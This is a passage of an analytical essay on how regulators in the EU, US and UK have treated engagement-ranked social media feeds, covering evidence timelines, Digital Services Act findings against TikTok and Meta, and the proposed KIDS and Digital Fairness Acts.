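A regulator might want to know how many teenagers lose sleep because of a feed. An audit could show that the feed keeps offering exciting videos at 2 a.m., and a survey could estimate how many teenagers say they stay up too late. Neither would show how many would have gone to bed earlier with a different ranking. The company could get the strongest evidence by comparing late-night use among groups given different feeds, and it may already have done so, but this evidence is also the hardest for outsiders to obtain.

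This affects what officials could have known at each stage of the AI Act.

| Date | Evidence or event |
|---|---|
| May 2020 | The press reveals Facebook's 64% figure |
| **April 2021** | **The Commission proposes the AI Act** |
| July 2021 | Mozilla publishes its report on YouTube regrets |
| September 2021 | The press publishes Facebook's documents on the 2018 change and on teenage girls |
| May 2023 | Milli and colleagues release their Twitter audit |
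| **June 2023** | **Parliament votes to list the largest feeds as high-risk** |
| August 2023 | Hosseinmardi and colleagues release their YouTube study |
| October 2023 | US states sue Meta |
| November 2023 | Amnesty International publishes its first TikTok tests |
| **December 2023** | **Negotiators agree on the AI Act; the Commission announces the "free-pass"** |
| October 2024 | TikTok's internal research becomes public |
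| March 2026 | Juries find against Meta and YouTube |

The Commission had little of this evidence when it drafted its proposal. The 64% figure was public but hard to interpret, and the survey on regret that the Commission's consultants cited did not isolate the effect of recommendations. Facebook already had its research on reshares and teenage girls, but outsiders could not read it. The Commission's complaint that solid evidence of harm was scarce was therefore reasonable in April 2021, though evidence about feeds was scarce partly because companies had kept their findings private.

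By December 2023, officials could read Facebook's documents, an audit showing that Twitter's ranking favoured political posts its users did not want, and tests in which TikTok recommended suicide videos to accounts posing as children. They could also read the YouTube study, which was evidence against the concern that recommenders promote political extremism. None of this evidence established how many people feeds harm. But the Commission's statement that recommenders pose little or no risk to people's rights or safety required evidence that the harm was rare or mild, and no audit, survey or leaked document had provided it.

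## What platform regulators have found since 2022

Outside researchers have had to work with test accounts, surveys and leaked slides, but the European Commission can demand a large platform's internal documents and data under the Digital Services Act. In 2026 it issued preliminary findings that the app designs of TikTok, Facebook and Instagram broke that law. There seems to be no final decision in any of these cases yet.

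### How the Digital Services Act applies to feeds

| Article | Who must comply | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Online platforms, except the smallest companies | Explain the main parameters of the recommender, why they matter, and any options for changing them |
| 34 | Very large platforms | Assess systemic risks every year, including how the recommender's design influences them |
| 35 | Very large platforms | Reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, which can include changing the recommender |
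| 38 | Very large platforms | Offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling |

None of these articles specifies what a feed should maximize. A platform can comply with Article 27 by disclosing that watch time matters most in its ranking, and keep ranking by it. Article 38 doesn't rule out ranking by engagement either. TikTok announced in 2023 that people who switched off personalisation would see videos that were popular in their area and around the world. That feed doesn't profile users, but popularity is still a form of engagement.

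Users must also be able to find the option and keep it. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to offer Dutch users a lasting choice of feed, because Facebook and Instagram kept returning them to the profiled one.

Articles 34 and 35 are more demanding and, unlike the AI Act's high-risk rules, don't depend on what a feed is meant for. The invented video app's purpose matches none of the uses those rules list, but Article 34 still requires the company to assess the effects of 60 million people using the feed, including effects that nobody intended. One of the four categories of risk covers public health, minors, and users' physical and mental well-being.

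The article does not mention addictive design, meaning features that encourage compulsive use. But Isola notes in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* that a recital refers to interfaces that "may stimulate behavioural addictions". Isola also describes a European Parliament resolution of 12 December 2023, three days after the Commission's "free-pass" statement. Parliament listed personalised recommendations among the features that can foster compulsive use, said EU law still did too little about such features, and asked the Commission to tackle them under Articles 34 and 35.

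### Rewards, autoplay and infinite scroll

The first compulsive-use case the Commission resolved concerned TikTok Lite, a version of the app launched in France and Spain in April 2024. Users earned points for watching videos, liking them, following creators and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for vouchers. The Commission objected that TikTok had not assessed the risks before the launch. It threatened to suspend the rewards and to fine the company up to 1% of its annual turnover for not handing over a risk assessment.

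TikTok replied that the rewards were for adults only and that it limited how many a user could earn in a day. It suspended the scheme within days, and that August it made a binding commitment to withdraw it permanently from the EU. The case took 105 days. It was unusually easy to resolve because TikTok could drop the rewards without changing its main product, and TikTok did not change how it ranked videos.

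An investigation that the Commission had opened in February 2024, before TikTok Lite appeared, dealt more directly with the app's core design. On 6 February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that this design was addictive. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) names infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the "highly personalised recommender system". The Commission argued that each new video acts as a reward, which strengthens the urge to keep scrolling and can put people into "autopilot mode". SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission relied on research linking this to compulsive behaviour and weaker self-control. The Commission also said that TikTok had disregarded warning signs in its own data, such as how long minors use the app at night and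 how often people open it.

A European Commission spokesperson was less careful with figures that day, saying at the *Midday press briefing from 06/02/2026* (2026) that TikTok had 170 million users in the EU and that most of them were children. That can't be right, because only about 80 million people in the EU are under 18. The spokesperson also said, more usefully, that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spend four to five hours a day on TikTok, which is well over a million children if the figure covers everyone of that age. Such long use is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show how much of the time is due to the ranking.

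In *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, Stokel-Walker (2026) interpreted the findings as an attempt to end infinite scroll. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025, so the maximum fine of 6% of sales would be about $11 billion. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to fight them by every available means.

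In July 2026 the Commission brought similar accusations against Facebook and Instagram, again using the phrase "autopilot mode". It told Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU*. A fine could reach about $12 billion, based on Meta's 2025 turnover of roughly $201 billion. Meta can respond before the Commission decides.

In separate findings that month, the European Commission asked TikTok to stop recommending minors' videos in the "For You" feed. This would protect teenagers who make videos but would not change how the feed ranks other videos for viewers.

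The Commission has also opened a case against the online shop Shein over its points and similar rewards for activity, and over how openly it explains its product recommender. The case shows that online shops, which officials often use as an example of harmless recommendation, can adopt the methods of a social network.

A preliminary finding is more like a charge than a verdict. IT-Online explains that the company may examine the Commission's files and reply in writing, and that the Commission consults a board of national regulators. The Commission can issue a non-compliance decision and a fine only after these steps, and the company can challenge them in court.

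### The case against TikTok's ranking

The European Commission's findings of 6 November 2026 concern the ranking itself. The Commission argues that the "For You" feed recommends more of one type of video the more a user interacts with it, and that this can be harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Martin quotes one official as saying the investigation was "addressing a business model". Officials believed it was the first enforcement action anywhere to directly challenge a major platform's engagement-based recommender.

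Investigators obtained TikTok's internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and system design specialists. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, such as those in the "what I eat in a day" trend. The Commission is concerned about the effect on a vulnerable person of seeing hundreds of these videos, even though a single one may be harmless. Officials said the remedy was not to remove content.

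This is a stronger basis than three test accounts, but the public can't check most of it. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't design around them. The number of videos is also weak evidence of how many people are affected. If each test account had watched 200 videos, 20,000 videos would come from only 100 accounts. TikTok, which has access to the evidence, rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026).

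The Commission has to show only that TikTok assessed a foreseeable risk badly or did too little to reduce it, not that the feed injured a particular number of people. TikTok had identified some of the risks itself, but officials concluded that its safeguards don't work. They found that its technique for varying the feed is ineffective, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that pressing "not interested" stops working after a while.

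The weakness of the "not interested" button shows that a platform can take users' wishes into account while giving them little effect. In the invented ranking example, a survey answer changed the order of two posts only when its weight was high enough. If TikTok gives "not interested" a small or fading weight, later viewing will soon outweigh it. The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users explicitly say they want rather than on signals such as viewing time.

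This remedy would address the misspecified objective better than it would address preference shaping. Someone who lingers on sad videos without wanting more could stop seeing them. But a teenager who has come to care intensely about being thin might ask for dieting videos, and a feed that supplied them would still do harm.

TikTok may already have better evidence about its safeguards. Martin reports, citing an internal review that Bloomberg had revealed, that the company withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10% of its users. The group included a 16-year-old American boy who took his own life in 2022, though his death alone cannot show what the feed caused. Comparing that group with other users could show whether the changes reduced exposure and perhaps harm, but no such comparison seems to have been published.

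### What the platforms wrote about their own risks

Very large platforms have had to assess their risks since 2023, and the first reports became public in November 2024. They show how each company described the problem before the Commission issued its findings. Instagram and Facebook did not treat addictive design as a separate risk. Meta said that well-being was relevant to every risk and already counted towards its severity scores. That is a defensible way to organise a report, but Isola found no specific analysis of features that keep people engaged and no concrete measures against compulsive use.

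TikTok's reports changed more:

| Report | Treatment of compulsive use |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Ten systemic risks, none of them about excessive use |
| 2024 | A new risk covering "online well-being"; a default limit of 60 minutes a day for minors |
| 2025 | A renamed category for "online engagement"; more specialist staff, but largely the same safeguards |

The new category appeared a few months after the Commission opened its investigation in February 2024. Isola thinks the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence, though TikTok did not link the two.

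By 2025 TikTok called rabbit holes "Concentrated Content". The company acknowledged that recommendations based on past engagement can narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing can harm their well-being even if every video follows the rules (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*).

TikTok rated its online engagement risks as medium-high in severity and "likely" in probability, and rated the risk remaining after safeguards as medium. In assessing itself, TikTok thus reported considerably more risk than the "minimal or no risk" that the Commission had attributed to recommenders in 2023. The comparison is imperfect because TikTok's rating also covers risks such as dangerous challenges and contact with strangers, so it doesn't show how risky TikTok considers the recommender alone.

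The evidence for the "medium" rating is weak. TikTok pointed to its removal of videos that break its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges, but rabbit holes consist mostly of videos that follow the rules. Suppose 30 of the 100 videos in a teenager's feed are about sadness, and two of those 30 break the rules. If TikTok removes both, it can report a 100% removal rate while the teenager still sees 28 videos about sadness.

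TikTok's main safeguard, a set of "dispersion models", is meant to limit repetition, but the company did not disclose how much repetition it tolerates. It measured other tools by how many people used them, not by whether they helped. A widely used tool may still have little effect. In internal research that became public in 2024, a reminder to take a break cut teenagers' use of the app by only 1.4%.

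According to Isola, TikTok based its risk assessment method partly on international standards such as those of ISO and IEC. The Commission still found the assessment inadequate. Those standards largely let a company decide which risks to accept, but under the Digital Services Act a regulator can disagree with the company's decision.

### Does addiction have a single cause?

One criticism of the Digital Services Act is that it treats addiction too mechanically. Its recitals refer to interfaces that "cause" or "stimulate" addictive behaviour, implying that a regulator could trace a person's compulsion to a particular feature. Psychologists describe a more complicated process, in which a person's mental health, circumstances and habits interact with software that adapts to their reactions. On this view, the wording suits cases with a visible trigger, such as TikTok Lite's payments, better than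 harm that builds up slowly from an ordinary feed. The reference to "serious" consequences could also exclude people who merely sleep badly or use an app more than they would like.

Looking for a single cause can mislead a regulator. Suppose, hypothetically, that people spend 60 minutes a day on an app with autoplay and infinite scroll. If only autoplay is removed, they spend 58 minutes, because they swipe to the next video. If only infinite scroll is removed, they also spend 58, because autoplay plays the next video for them. If both are removed, they spend 45. A regulator who tested each feature separately would conclude that neither matters much, although together they account for a quarter of the time.

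Enforcement in 2026 has been broader than this criticism implies. In February the Commission examined four features together, and in November it looked at the cumulative effect of individually harmless videos. The recitals also say only that an interface "may" have these effects, and Article 34 covers foreseeable risks. But the courts have not yet ruled on how strong the causal link must be, and TikTok or Meta could use the narrower reading in an appeal.

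Under a looser standard, regulators would ask whether a design foreseeably contributes to compulsive use. This would resemble the "substantial factor" test that the Los Angeles jury applied to Meta and YouTube, and it would fit the psychology better. But almost any enjoyable product contributes to someone's overuse, so regulators would still have to decide how much contribution is too much.

### The proposed KIDS Act and Digital Fairness Act

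In autumn 2026 the Commission proposed two further laws. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that these proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Parliament and the Council have yet to agree to either.

The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* of 17 September would stop children under 15 from opening their own accounts on social networks and video platforms that pose a risk to them. Under the draft, a service is risky if it has any one of five features. One of these is a recommender based on profiling, according to *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts* (Rijo, 2026). The Commission had called the same type of software minimal-risk three years earlier.

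Under Article 9, social media and video platforms must not be designed or run in ways that are "intended or likely" to encourage compulsive use by minors, as Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* The words "or likely" avoid the AI Act's difficulty with intention. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said platforms would have to show that they are "safe by design". That would reverse the AI Act's default, which puts feeds in the lowest risk tier.

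Article 10 would regulate the ranking of posts for everyone under 18. Rijo lists its main requirements:

- The recommender must give "primary weight" to preferences that users state explicitly.
- Recommendations driven by implicit engagement signals, such as how long someone watches, must be off by default.
- Companies must evaluate the system with measures of quality, safety and mental health.

The last requirement is close to what IEEE 7010 recommends, but would be compulsory. "Primary weight" could be hard to interpret. In the invented ranking example, both posts had a survey weight of 3, but the survey supplied 72% of Post A's score and only 39% of Post B's. A regulator would need to decide whether the rule applies to the formula or to the scores it produces. Officials told reporters that the Act would prohibit relying "solely" on engagement signals, which is weaker than requiring them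 to be off by default.

The idea predates this proposal. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors that, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, were the first regulatory framework to distinguish implicit engagement signals from explicit user input. The European Parliament objected that the guidelines were not binding. In November 2025 it called for a ban on engagement-based recommendation for minors (*Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*).

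Adults would get much less protection. The Digital Fairness Act, proposed on 11 November 2026, would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices. Article 17 recognises that autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and rewards for daily use can encourage compulsive use, but mostly requires companies to let users turn these features off. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, reports that the Commission considered turning them off by default for everyone. It rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models, days after an official had described the TikTok case as a challenge to a business model.

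Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for EDRi, fears a repeat of cookie banners, with so many settings that people give up. In the public consultation, 58% of those who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred such features to be off until users switch them on. This was not a representative poll, since people with strong views are more likely to take part. Many adults like autoplay, which is the argument for leaving it on and letting users switch it off. But experience with default settings suggests that most people would never change the setting, whether it started on or off.

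Another provision may matter more for feeds. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome a clarification that continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision". This would settle for consumer law a point that the AI Act's ban on manipulation leaves open. A regulator could then ask whether an interface had distorted a user's decision to keep watching.

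The Digital Fairness Act would apply to traders of any size, online and offline. The Commission could itself investigate some widespread breaches and fine traders up to 6% of their worldwide turnover, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force.

### Feed laws in the United States and the United Kingdom

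California and New York both passed laws in 2024 that restrict "addictive feeds" for minors. Without a parent's consent, a platform may not select posts for a minor based on personal data such as viewing history, though it may still show posts from accounts the minor follows. New York's restrictions take effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalises the rules she proposed in September 2025. From 1 January 2027, California's law requires platforms to work out which users are minors.

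Platforms argue that ordering posts is speech protected by the US Constitution. In 2024 the Supreme Court accepted this for feeds that apply a platform's own content standards. It left open whether the same is true of algorithms that respond solely to how users behave. A company might therefore have a weaker free-speech defence the more purely its feed follows engagement.

In September 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block California's restrictions on feeds as a whole, although it blocked a rule about showing minors the number of likes. It held that the trade group NetChoice could not challenge the feed restrictions on behalf of all its members, because the answer depends on how each feed works. Meta, Google and TikTok then filed their own lawsuits. Some states have also reached settlements, including Alabama's with TikTok, but EU officials said that settlement addressed the recommender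 in less depth than their own case.

The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 focuses on content. Since July 2025, services likely to attract children have had to keep material such as the promotion of suicide and eating disorders out of children's feeds, and make some other harmful material less prominent. A service can meet these duties and still maximize watch time with the remaining videos. The UK has also announced a social media ban for under-16s (LaCasse, *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*), which would remove many children from these feeds without changing what the feeds maximize for everyone else.

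### Did platform law fill the gap?

The AI Act's negotiators were justified in leaving out feeds only if platform law dealt with them. One reason to doubt that it does is that some of its duties apply only to platforms with at least 45 million EU users. A network with 40 million could copy TikTok's ranking without having to assess systemic risks or offer a feed without profiling, though it would still have to protect minors, avoid manipulative interfaces and explain the ranking's main parameters. But the entry that Parliament proposed for the AI Act's high-risk list, which was rejected, used the same threshold, so adopting it would not have closed this gap.

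Slow enforcement is a more serious problem. BEUC's *Commission’s preliminary findings against TikTok under the DSA* (2026) welcomed the February findings but called enforcement slow. The Commission opened its investigation of TikTok's rabbit holes on 19 February 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach preliminary findings. In its case against X over misleading verification badges, almost 17 months passed between the preliminary findings and the final decision in December 2025. At the same pace, a decision on TikTok's ranking would come in about April 2028, before any appeal, and a child who joined TikTok at 13 when the investigation began would by then be 17.

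The AI Act would probably not have been faster than the Digital Services Act (DSA). Its requirements for listed high-risk uses now start in December 2027, and would presumably have started then for feeds too if they had been listed. By then, very large platforms will have been assessing systemic risks under the DSA for more than four years.

The hardest test is whether any regulator has made a platform rank its main feed by something other than engagement.

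| Measure | Would the feed's objective have to change? |
|---|---|
| TikTok Lite commitment (2024) | No; only the rewards ended |
| Findings on Facebook and Instagram (July 2026) | No; the announced demand concerns autoplay and infinite scroll |
| Findings on TikTok's rabbit holes (November 2026) | Yes, if the Commission confirms them and its demand |
| KIDS Act, Article 10 | Yes by default for minors, if it becomes law |
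| Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 | No; it mainly adds off switches |
| California and New York laws | Not necessarily; a feed could show minors whatever is most popular overall |
| UK Online Safety Act | No; it filters or demotes certain content |

No regulator appears to have imposed such a change in a final decision, and the Commission first demanded one almost three years after it announced the "free-pass". TikTok could argue that the demand interferes with its freedom to conduct a business, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. The Commission rejected that argument from X, and Isola explains that EU law allows such limits if they are proportionate. But X only had to change a badge. TikTok would have a stronger case that the change affects the core of its business, because advertising revenue depends on how long people watch.
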